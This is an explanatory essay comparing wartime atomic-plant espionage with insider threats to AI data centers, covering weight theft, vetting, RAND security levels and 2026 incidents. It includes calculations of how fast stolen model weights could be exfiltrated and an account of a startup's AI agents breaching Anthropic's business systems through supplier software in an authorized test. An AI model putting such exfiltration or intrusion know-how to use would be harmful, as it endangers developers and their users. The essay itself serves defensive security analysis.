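Google found Ding's uploads because its network had recorded them. A person who memorized what was in a building, or photographed it with a personal phone, might leave no such record. Companies can also deal with an incident quietly. Google at first had Ding sign a statement, and if the matter had ended there, the public would probably never have heard of him.

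Governments may keep silent too, as the Army did in Hiskey's case and the FBI in Koval's. If a spy who began work at an AI data center in 2024 went unnoticed for about ten years, as Koval did after reaching Oak Ridge, investigators would start looking in about 2034, and the public might not find out until much later.

Public cases probably also overrepresent people who steal for profit, especially careless ones. Chhabria described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. To make money from the theft, Ding had to tell investors what he could build, which is how Google caught him. An intelligence officer already has an employer who wants the information, so he does not need to advertise.

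## Atomic plants and AI data centers compared

The Soviet penetration of the Manhattan Project suggests an argument for guarding AI data centers closely:

1. Soviet intelligence had people at the bomb's production sites as well as at its design laboratory.
2. What they learned at the production sites was useful.
3. AI data centers hold secrets about as valuable as those of the laboratories that design AI models.
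4. Data centers therefore need protection as strong as the laboratories'.

"Laboratory" here means an AI developer's offices, researchers and internal documents. The data center, where the developer's models train and run, is usually somewhere else.

The cases of Koval and Russell McNutt support the claim that spies can get access to production sites, although Moscow got far more from Los Alamos than from the plants. The claim that the information they get is useful is weaker, since Koval's best-supported report, on Dayton's output, would have done little to help build a bomb. The history shows that information can leak from production sites and that some of it is worth having. Whether this applies to AI depends on what could be stolen from a data center.

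### Four things a site can give away

A spy at a production site might steal the product itself or learn how it is made, how fast it is produced, or how the site is linked to others. The table compares these for the atomic plants, AI data centers and AI chip plants.

| | Atomic plant, 1945 | AI data center, 2026 | Chip plant, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Plutonium, enriched uranium, polonium; a theft leaves a gap in the stock | Model weights; a theft leaves the original in place | Chips; useful only in large numbers |
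| Method | Built into the equipment, so staff learned parts of it | Training code is on the computers; the reasons for it are mostly with researchers | Hundreds of steps, each known to some engineers and suppliers |
| Rate of output | Top Secret | Capacity largely public, use of it mostly secret | Sales partly public |
| Links between sites | Secret | Owners and main tenants often public, location of copies mostly secret | Some large customers public |

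### Copying the product

A bomb required several kilograms of plutonium, a scarce and toxic metal, and the people who made it would have noticed if a spy had stolen that much. Even a successful theft would have given Moscow one bomb and no way to make another.

Model weights are numbers that a thief can copy. If a model has a trillion of these numbers, called parameters, and the developer stores each in one byte, the file is one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A connection that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second could send the file's 8 trillion bits in a little over 13 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, it would take about 27 minutes. A thief could also send the file much more slowly to avoid attention. At one megabit a second, a small fraction of what an ordinary home connection can carry, one terabyte would take about 93 days. Linwei Ding's uploads from Google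 went unnoticed for much longer than that.

This calculation holds only if the thief has found a complete, readable copy and a clear path out of the building. Encryption and limits on outgoing traffic are meant to prevent this. A model of this size is also too big to fit in one chip's memory, so a technician who took a single chip from a rack would not get the whole model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying weights leaves the original untouched and is easy to miss. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

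*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes model weights as potentially worth billions of dollars and strategically important to states. However, they lose value quickly. As developers find better methods, a rival needs less computing power to train a model as good as the stolen one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the computing power needed to match a given capability level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. It contrasts this with an older estimate of about 3, which covers only the first stage of training and an earlier period. The computing power needed to match a stolen model would halve every two to three months on the newer estimate and about every seven and a half months on the older one. Polonium's half-life falls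 between the two, so a country relying on stolen models would need a continuous supply of them, much as the bomb makers needed a continuous supply of polonium.

A thief who had the weights would still need chips to run the model. A country short of chips could run fewer copies and serve fewer people.

Even so, the comparison with atomic plants most understates the danger of losing the product itself. Plutonium was hard to steal, and a thief with one bomb's worth could use it only once. Someone who steals a model's weights once can run as many full copies of the model as they have chips for. The file is also the same whether it is stolen from a data center or the laboratory. The claim that data centers' secrets are as valuable as the laboratory's is therefore true of those that hold a leading model's weights. It may even be too weak, since the researchers may never have a full copy in their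 own offices.

### Who knows the method

People who ran, repaired or leak-tested the equipment at Oak Ridge and Dayton learned part of the production method, whether or not anyone meant them to, because the method was built into the equipment. A data center technician can replace a failed chip without learning anything about the model it was training.

What a person can learn at an AI data center depends on whether they have access to the building or to the machines. Someone who works in the building can see which chips it uses, how they are wired and cooled, and how often they break. These details are useful to anyone building a data center, and much of what Ding took from Google was of this kind. Someone with access to the machines could read the training code and perhaps the training data, because training can't run without both on the machines.

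Other parts of the method may not be in the data center in any usable form, such as why the researchers chose one recipe over another, what they plan to try next and which ideas failed. Failed ideas were easier to learn about at an atomic plant. When the Army gave up on thermal diffusion, it shut a factory, and everyone who worked there knew. An AI developer can give up on a training method without closing anything, because the same chips are used for another job.

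How much this matters depends on where progress in AI comes from. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote that recent growth in what models can do has come mostly from algorithmic progress, which means getting better results from the same amount of computing. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he reported that most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new records. He also compared three older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. The gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks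 and gets feedback. That stage also uses computing power, so better algorithms may not explain the whole gain.

If Kaplan is right, the secrets most worth stealing are ideas, which would be worth more to a rival than the layout of a building. Some are short enough to memorize. This counts against the claim that data centers as a whole are as sensitive as laboratories, because guards, electricians and cooling engineers have no ordinary reason to come across a training recipe. The machines could still be as sensitive, because they have to run the recipe.

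Other statements put more weight on computing power. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls it "the most important ingredient" for developing frontier models, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes the story of AI progress as "dominated by scale." (Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on the AI industry.) Kaplan himself calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. These views are less opposed than they look, because researchers use a great deal of computing power to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

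software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Doubling computing power while holding research labor constant would then speed up progress by about 37 percent. The exponents are one modeler's choice, and Tadepalli does not base his argument on them.

A stolen method is valuable because those experiments are expensive. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. A thief with the finished method could skip many of the experiments behind it, just as a rival could have skipped many experiments by knowing which uranium enrichment method had prevailed.

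A rival with few chips would benefit less from a stolen method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements yield large gains only in large training runs. In his made-up example, the same technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Many of the companies with most to learn are short of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in one recent year as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. A stolen method would probably be most useful to another large developer, or to a state able to assemble a great many chips.

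### What outsiders can already work out about output

Dayton's production figures were Top Secret. Owners of AI data centers cannot hide their capacity nearly as well, and some advertise it.

Epoch AI estimates a data center's computing capacity from satellite images, building and air-quality permits, and companies' own statements. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside the building or on its roof, where a satellite can photograph it. Analysts identify the type of equipment, count the units and measure the fans. From this they estimate how much heat the site can remove, and so how much power its computers can draw. They then estimate the computing capacity from that power and the type of chip. If they do not know the type, they infer it from which chips the owner was buying at the time.

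At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit for the site implied. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and put the site at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size. Epoch estimates that 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

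Epoch AI uses this method to cover 96 data centers with a combined computing load of 15.1 gigawatts. It estimates that they hold about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could be from 30 to 79 percent. The table gives its figures for the four largest by power. An "H100 equivalent" is the computing performance of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The last column is the third divided by the second.

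| Site (owner) | Computing load (megawatts) | H100 equivalents | H100 equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Fairwater, Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

Colossus 2 draws less power than New Carlisle but has about a third more computing capacity, because its chips do more computation per watt. An observer who counted only cooling fans would rank the two sites' computing capacity in the wrong order. Moscow would have had similar difficulty estimating a number of bombs from Koval's polonium figures.

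Company documents also reveal computing capacity and spending. OpenAI has published its total capacity, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converts the last figure into 1.74 million H100 equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million, though the two methods agree less well for 2024. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

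AI companies already study one another this way. OpenAI sent its investors a memo estimating that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells companies a model of data-center construction based partly on satellite images. Outsiders can study China's sites too. In November 2026, Epoch published a report on Huawei's data center at Horinger. An intelligence service doesn't need an agent like Koval inside these data centers to learn how big they are.

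### What stays hidden

Capacity is an upper limit on what a data center does. Epoch says that average power use is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, and that who uses a site, and how much of it they use, is "often secret." Outsiders know least about how a developer divides its computing time between training new models, running experiments and serving customers.

Some of this information is public as rough totals. Besides the split in its share-offering documents, Anthropic published figures for one week in July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6 percent of the computing used for research and development that week, and research led by AI itself took about 12 percent. These figures are too broad to show when the next model will be ready or how large its training run is, which are the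 nearest equivalents to Groves's August 1945 forecast of when he would have his next bombs.

An insider at a data center might learn some of it. A technician could notice that one customer had kept an entire building busy for weeks, which would suggest a large training run, and could report when the run stopped. Someone with access to the scheduling software would know more. Such information resembles the output figure that Lota says Koval sent from Dayton.

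It is less clear that society should want such figures kept secret. Several people in the industry now want more of them made public so that governments and competitors can tell whether everyone is keeping to an agreed pace, whereas Groves would never have published Dayton's output to reassure Moscow. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular publication of how developers allocate computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose audited disclosures based on logs of every job a company runs. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of his company's training progress, but he acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in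 Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

### The links between sites

If Koval reported that Oak Ridge's polonium went to Los Alamos, he gave away part of how the weapon worked. Few links between AI sites could reveal anything so basic, because everyone knows what an AI data center is for. Whose models a large site runs is usually no secret either, as the names "Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle" and "OpenAI Stargate Abilene" show.

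The links that carry model weights matter more. A developer that serves customers from several data centers needs a copy of the model in each, and a map of those copies would help a thief pick the easiest target. Suppose the chance of a successful theft is 1 percent a year at any one site, and the sites are independent. With ten sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. If one of the ten is badly run, most of the risk comes from that site.

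Polonium did not have this problem, because sending some to Los Alamos left less of it in Dayton. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a small number of places, such as the data center that trained it and a few others. The paper suggests this so that outsiders can monitor how the model is used, but fewer copies would also give thieves fewer targets.

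Network connections between data centers are harder to see in satellite images than cooling towers. Epoch counts neighboring buildings as one data center if they are up to about 10 kilometers apart and share an owner or operator, and it notes that they "may or may not be networked together." Whether the buildings can work together on a single training run affects how large a model they could train, so an insider could provide useful information that satellites miss.

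### Chip plants and suppliers

Chip plants resemble the atomic plants more closely than data centers do. Their product is physical, and a thief would need a lot of it. A thief could smuggle out a few chips, but matching Colossus 2 would take the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, and buying them would be simpler, with or without a license.

The secret worth stealing from a chip plant is the production method. As at Oak Ridge, it is spread across equipment, materials and the habits of people who have spent years learning what works, and a rival who fully understands the physics may still be unable to reproduce it. The alleged theft from TSMC concerned a single step. A spy would have to collect many such pieces, or find the few people whose jobs, like Koval's, let them see several.

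Chip output is partly public. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Amazon has disclosed deploying 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026. These figures come from companies that design or use chips. A chip plant's own records would also show how many chips fail inspection, and so how well its manufacturing process works.

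Companies that sell chips and cloud computing know who is buying and how much, and stock-market rules require them to publish some of this information. Nvidia's annual report mentions that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company," a phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, accounts for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue through cloud providers. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial adviser's blog, Anthropic's two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only as part of bigger totals. SpaceX's prospectus lists a smaller deal in full, a contract worth $1.25 billion a month. Contractors who build data centers also publish details about them. For example, Crusoe, which built the Abilene site, gave the site's power capacity and number of chips in a report on its social and environmental impact. McNutt's drawings of K-25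 also came from a contractor, but he had to smuggle them out.

### Buildings that belong to someone else

Private contractors ran the plants at Oak Ridge and Dayton, but they all worked for the Army, which imposed a single set of security rules. AI developers have no such arrangement. According to Epoch, other companies own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. SpaceX has its own AI developer, SpaceXAI, which competes with Anthropic.

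A developer that rents space in a data center may not choose the guards, technicians or contractors who work where its models run. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their own services, and Epoch notes that a developer may lack operational control over the machines those services use. The owner might also keep some details of its hardware from its tenants.

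Many data centers also serve many customers at once, most of whom have nothing to do with frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller models and the like. A thief might still want some of that, but it is not comparable to the weights of a leading model. A general claim about the secrets of "AI data centers" is therefore wrong for many of them, and where it is right, it may apply to only part of the work done in the building.

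### From equal value to equal protection

Even if a particular data center holds secrets as valuable as the laboratory's, it does not necessarily need equally strong protection. How much protection a secret deserves depends on its value, how easily someone could take it from that site, whether they could get it elsewhere, and how much expense and disruption the protection would cause. Groves accepted this when he cleared people he had doubts about because the project needed them. Strict measures to hide a data center's power capacity would be expensive and achieve little, because observers could estimate it from the cooling equipment on the roof.

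The inference does hold for model weights, though for a reason that has little to do with Koval. A copy from the data center is as good as a copy from the laboratory, so a thief will go wherever it is easier to get one. Extra protection for either site is mostly wasted if the other is easier to rob. The same reasoning applies to training code wherever a complete copy exists.

The measures can differ because people's jobs require different access. A researcher may need to work with the weights every day, while an electrician needs only to reach the wiring. A data center could protect the weights equally well by letting the electrician into the building but making sure that nothing he can touch contains a readable copy. Compartmentalization was supposed to set similar limits at Oak Ridge, but Koval's job got him past many of them.

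The laboratories' security is also a doubtful standard for data centers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that security that could stop the most capable states might take many years to build. If a developer's offices would not keep out a service like the GRU, bringing its data centers up to the same level would leave the weights exposed in both places.

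## Protecting AI data centers and vetting the people who work in them

Koval's job at Oak Ridge gave him a reason to visit many of its buildings, so he did not have to break into them. AI data centers also have jobs that give this kind of access, and the people who do them often do not work for the developer whose models run there. Defenders can start by listing these jobs and what each one lets a person see, touch or control.

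### Jobs that cross boundaries

| Role | Where the work leads | What the person can reach | What the job does not require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities engineer | Power and cooling systems, often in every building | Equipment that can shut a building down, and signs of how hard its machines are working | Any contact with data |
| Hardware technician | The racks of machines | Chips, drives and cables | Readable contents |
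| Safety staff | Any space with a fire, electrical or chemical hazard | Layouts and accident records | A login |
| Contractor | The equipment or software the contractor's firm supplies, sometimes for several AI companies | That product, in person or over a network | The rest of the site |
| Operator's administrator | Few rooms but many machines | Accounts, settings and software on thousands of machines | A tenant's model weights in readable form |

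Safety staff at a data center have the job most like Koval's. But Koval had to know what the plants were making to protect people from it. The dangers in a data center, such as high voltage and fire-suppression gas, are the same whichever company's model is running, so a company can fully inform its safety staff about the hazards without telling them about the models.

The operator's administrators have access closer to what Kramish thought Koval had. They work for the company that owns the machines and can reach those in different buildings from a desk, so guards and fences hardly restrict them.

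IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 security experts, notes that a leading model's weights are too large to memorize or pass on by talking. A data center's layout, equipment and working habits are harder to protect, because people learn them just by doing their jobs.

Designers can also reduce the number of people who need to go inside a data center. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides by Comer and Young (2026), lists human presence and the flow of materials among the basic design choices for a data center that must withstand attacks by a state. Fewer visits mean less to supervise, but broken machines may sit idle for longer.

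### What the defenses do against an insider

If a model's weights are encrypted in storage, a technician who replaces a failed drive cannot read them without the key. Encryption does not stop an administrator who can use the key, so the developer, or a team with no other power over the machines, should control the key.

The chips still have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Encryption in use, also called confidential computing, keeps the readable weights inside protected hardware and releases the key only after checking that approved software is running. It is meant to keep out even the machines' administrators. However, the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group drafting a security standard for AI, reports that chips vary in how much of this they can do and that manufacturers' commercial guarantees do not cover physical attacks. Data centers therefore have to control who gets near the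 racks.

Limiting how much data can leave a data center slows the theft of a model's weights. If the weights take up one terabyte and the defender wants a complete copy to take at least a year to leave, the machines can send out no more than about 250 kilobits a second on average. If one user's answer streams at 400 characters a second, or about 3.2 kilobits, that is enough for only about 80 answers at a time. A limit this strict might suit machines that only train a model, but a busy public service would need a much higher limit and some way to check that the outgoing data is really answers.

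The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods that work in ordinary office networks may be infeasible at the volumes of data AI systems move. It adds that shutting machines down to contain an incident wastes expensive computing time, which gives the operator a reason to hesitate.

A two-person rule requires a second authorized person to approve or attend a sensitive action, such as copying weights or opening a rack. A lone spy then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. If two of 100 administrators were working for the same thief and the company paired people at random, the chance that the two would be paired together would be about 1 percent. The rule does much less to stop a spy who only observes. A second health physicist walking beside Koval could have stopped him from taking a sample, but Koval would still have remembered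 what he saw.

Logs help only if someone reads them. Google had the record of Linwei Ding's first upload for 19 months before checking it. Separation of duties makes logs more trustworthy by preventing administrators from editing the record of their own actions. It also stops people from approving their own requests for access.

Background checks cover information that machines cannot record. An employer can confirm past jobs and degrees with former employers and schools, which would have exposed Koval's false employment history. The employer also has to repeat the checks, because after people are hired they can run into debt, come under pressure or start a rival company, as Ding did while he worked at Google.

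### RAND's five security levels

Most current work rates the strength of defenses on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, a research organization. The scale has five security levels, defined by the attackers a system could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs; Level 2, professional hackers with modest resources; Level 3, criminal syndicates and insiders; Level 4, the routine operations of leading states; and Level 5, the operations those states care about most. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the company of one of the co-authors, the report identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated which kinds of attackers could carry out each.

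The levels on this scale address very different kinds of insider. Level 3 covers people like Ding, who seems to have acted for himself and his company. Koval was also an insider, but he worked for a state that had trained him and given him a handler, and that could wait years for results. Stopping someone like him falls under Levels 4 and 5, so a company that says it guards against insiders may not mean insiders like Koval.

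The scale was designed for model weights, which are stored as files. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapted it to the methods and know-how that make AI systems better, listing 44 ways to steal them and defining a separate set of five levels. Encryption protects much less of this knowledge than it does of weights, because the knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A thief can pick up some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

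### Work on Level 5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of a standard for Level 5, the highest security level. It is an overlay, which selects and tightens requirements from an existing federal catalogue of security controls. This version, last updated on June 4, 2026, lists 43 controls. It concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce because companies have to plan these years ahead. The SL5 Task Force aims for Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It wants developers to be able to adopt Level 5 within six months of deciding to, but does not expect them to adopt it at once.

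According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the taskforce has more than 50 participants, including people from AI companies, data-center operators and chip suppliers. Their involvement should make the standard more practical, but it also means that many of the people writing the standard work for companies that would have to pay to meet it.

One open problem in the draft is how to secure fast network links between sites. If nobody can secure them well enough, large transfers would have to travel on physical media. The SL5 Task Force says this would greatly restrict training a model across distant data centers and might rule it out. That would be a serious drawback of Level 5 for a developer that plans to use several sites for one training run.

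RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic. It describes Level 5 data centers that could be built today with proven technology, including strictly separated sections and data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. These data centers would only run trained models, and RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response. Securing them is much easier than securing the enormous, constantly changing systems on which developers train new models, so the report does not show that the Task Force's later date is too cautious.

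*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led the 2024 report, calls for a national program to reach the highest security level. He argues that states are not the only concern, because AI models will increasingly help weaker attackers too.

### Commitments, federal rules and the plan for Oak Ridge

Developers' public commitments are uneven, and few deal in detail with data centers the developers don't own. One exception was the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to documenting how models above a certain level of capability would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment. When Anthropic put the standard into effect that month, it described limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorize access to model weights. But the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state,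 so it would not have covered Koval, who was both.

Promising to document a partner's safeguards is also weaker than promising that the partner's staff will meet a given standard. A tenant can write the stronger promise into the lease if the owner agrees, but the owner may have little reason to agree when computing power is scarce.

No general federal law sets security rules for private AI data centers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft by insiders and outsiders. The law applies to the developer rather than the data center's owner, and it does not require any particular background checks.

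The federal government has focused on writing standards. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert of August 4, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has released a draft that compares the threats to AI data centers with existing protections. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for standards for high-security sites. NIST's publications generally bind private companies only if a law or contract adopts them. Other standards are coming. The agenda of a July workshop held by NIST (2026) included talks on a RAND standard for Level 3, the Level 5 overlay and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

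The government has more control on its own land. In 2025 the Department of Energy chose four federal sites for private AI data centers and power plants, and called the effort "the next Manhattan Project." One is the Oak Ridge Reservation, where Koval worked. Another, at Paducah, Kentucky, is a former gaseous diffusion plant like K-25. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers* then invited companies to bid for long-term leases at Oak Ridge, which they would fund entirely themselves. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that the department particularly wanted proposals using nuclear and geothermal power.

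The Savannah River Site in South Carolina, another of the four, appears to be further along. On July 20, 2026, the NNSA, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to begin negotiating a lease for a one-gigawatt data center there, but this was not a final agreement (NNSA, 2026).

A data center at Oak Ridge would not automatically have the security that the Army imposed on its wartime contractors there. A company that leases the land hires its own staff, who do not need a government clearance just because the land is federal. The department could still require vetting, inspections and incident reports as conditions of the lease, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs.

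### Two incidents in October 2026

On October 26, 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own, had entered some of Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the test was part of a program in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and office administration.

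凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's story, adds that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The data Cathedral did reach included meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, messages about advanced models, and some business contacts and basic account records. Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models.

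The separation between office systems and model weights therefore seems to have held. But the messages about advanced models may have contained the kind of know-how that RAND's newer report covers, and salary records could help a foreign service decide whom to approach. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post, said the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought outside software was difficult for every company to manage, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

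Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before the startup reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Google took far longer to discover Ding's uploads, but the word "some" implies that Anthropic's monitoring missed the rest of Cathedral's activity. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had minimized its access to data.

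In the second incident, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on September 30 plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on October 9. The complaint alleges that Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, where executives discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). OpenAI determined that someone had installed the device around September 28 and that its contents were encrypted.

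ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera at the time. OpenAI added one, and the FBI says it later filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings.

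Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He is not charged with espionage. Prosecutors said he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), Alfozan's lawyer wrote that prosecutors had conceded they had no new evidence that he stole trade secrets, and none that he worked for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that his request for bail wrongly assumed their investigation was over.

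In late November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that he was to pay half and three old friends were to guarantee the rest. His trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, before Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case.

Encrypting the weights would not have protected what people said in that room, whoever planted the recorder. The relevant defenses were locks, cameras and regular searches, and a search of some kind apparently found the recorder within about two days. Neither incident happened in a data center or tested how well an operator vets its technicians, but they suggest that thieves may turn to conversations and suppliers as weights become harder to steal.

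### Would vetting slow the building boom?

Companies are building data centers in a hurry, and each background check delays someone's start. A site with 1,000 workers that replaces 3 percent of them a month would have about 60 jobs empty at any time if every new hire waited two months for a check. At the 6.6 percent monthly turnover of the wartime Oak Ridge plants, 132 jobs would be empty.

A company can greatly reduce hiring delays by reserving the longest checks for the most sensitive jobs. If only 200 of 1,000 jobs give access to racks, keys or administrator accounts, a two-month check for those jobs leaves about 12 of them empty at 3 percent monthly turnover. New employees can also start with an escort or on less sensitive work. Most construction workers leave before any model weights arrive, so inspecting the finished building may be a better use of money than investigating everyone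 who helped build it.

Some delay would remain, and rivals who skipped the checks would gain from it. But vetting has to begin early, because a company that opens a site with unvetted staff must later investigate people it already depends on. Similarly, for the buildings, the security firm Lava Labs warns against using an ordinary data center as the blueprint for an AI one, in an analysis described by SecurityWeek. Groves accepted hurried checks because he feared Germany would get the bomb first, which is a better excuse than a race for market share.

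### Nationality is a poor filter

Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi, but screening out foreigners would be unfair to the great majority who have done nothing wrong, and AI companies would lose many of their best people. Federal law also generally forbids rejecting workers because of their national origin, with some exceptions for national security.

It would have missed the Iowa-born Koval and most of the other known Soviet sources, because McNutt, Hiskey, Seborer, Hall and Greenglass were all born in the United States.

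Recent cases also involve U.S. citizens. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) announced charges against four people, two of them U.S. citizens, accused of conspiring to send advanced Nvidia chips to China illegally. In another case, the department accused two Chinese nationals of trying to recruit American service members for China. If a foreign service can recruit people who already have access, their citizenship reveals little about whether they are a security risk.

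Asking every applicant the same questions is fairer than screening by nationality and more likely to work. An employer can check whether an applicant's history is true, whether it has unexplained gaps, and whether someone could put pressure on the applicant. Koval would have had trouble with all three, since his wife and parents were in the Soviet Union. The question about pressure will still affect people with families in authoritarian countries more than others. They are sometimes the victims of that pressure, and an employer that rejects applicants for having relatives abroad is in effect screening by nationality again. It could instead offer help to employees who report being approached.

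Even a good check will flag mostly honest people. Suppose one applicant in 2,000 is a spy, roughly the rate of known spies among the project's soldiers, and a check flags 90 percent of spies and 2 percent of everyone else. Among 2,000 applicants, it would flag about 40 honest people and, most likely, the one spy. A flag is therefore a reason to ask more questions, and the applicant needs a chance to answer them before losing the job.

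### Secrecy and outside oversight

Need-to-know rules can keep out regulators, independent evaluators and reporters along with spies. They can also discourage employees from warning anyone about a dangerous model, or let a company hide an embarrassing breach by calling it sensitive. The FBI kept Koval's case from the public for half a century, though for much of that time there was little left to protect.

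A company can vet outside inspectors as it vets its own staff and let them watch its security controls operate without giving them a copy of the weights. It can publish its access rules, how often it tests them and how many security incidents it has had, since none of this requires revealing a key or a floor plan. Employees need a way to report concerns about managers without those managers being able to monitor the reports.

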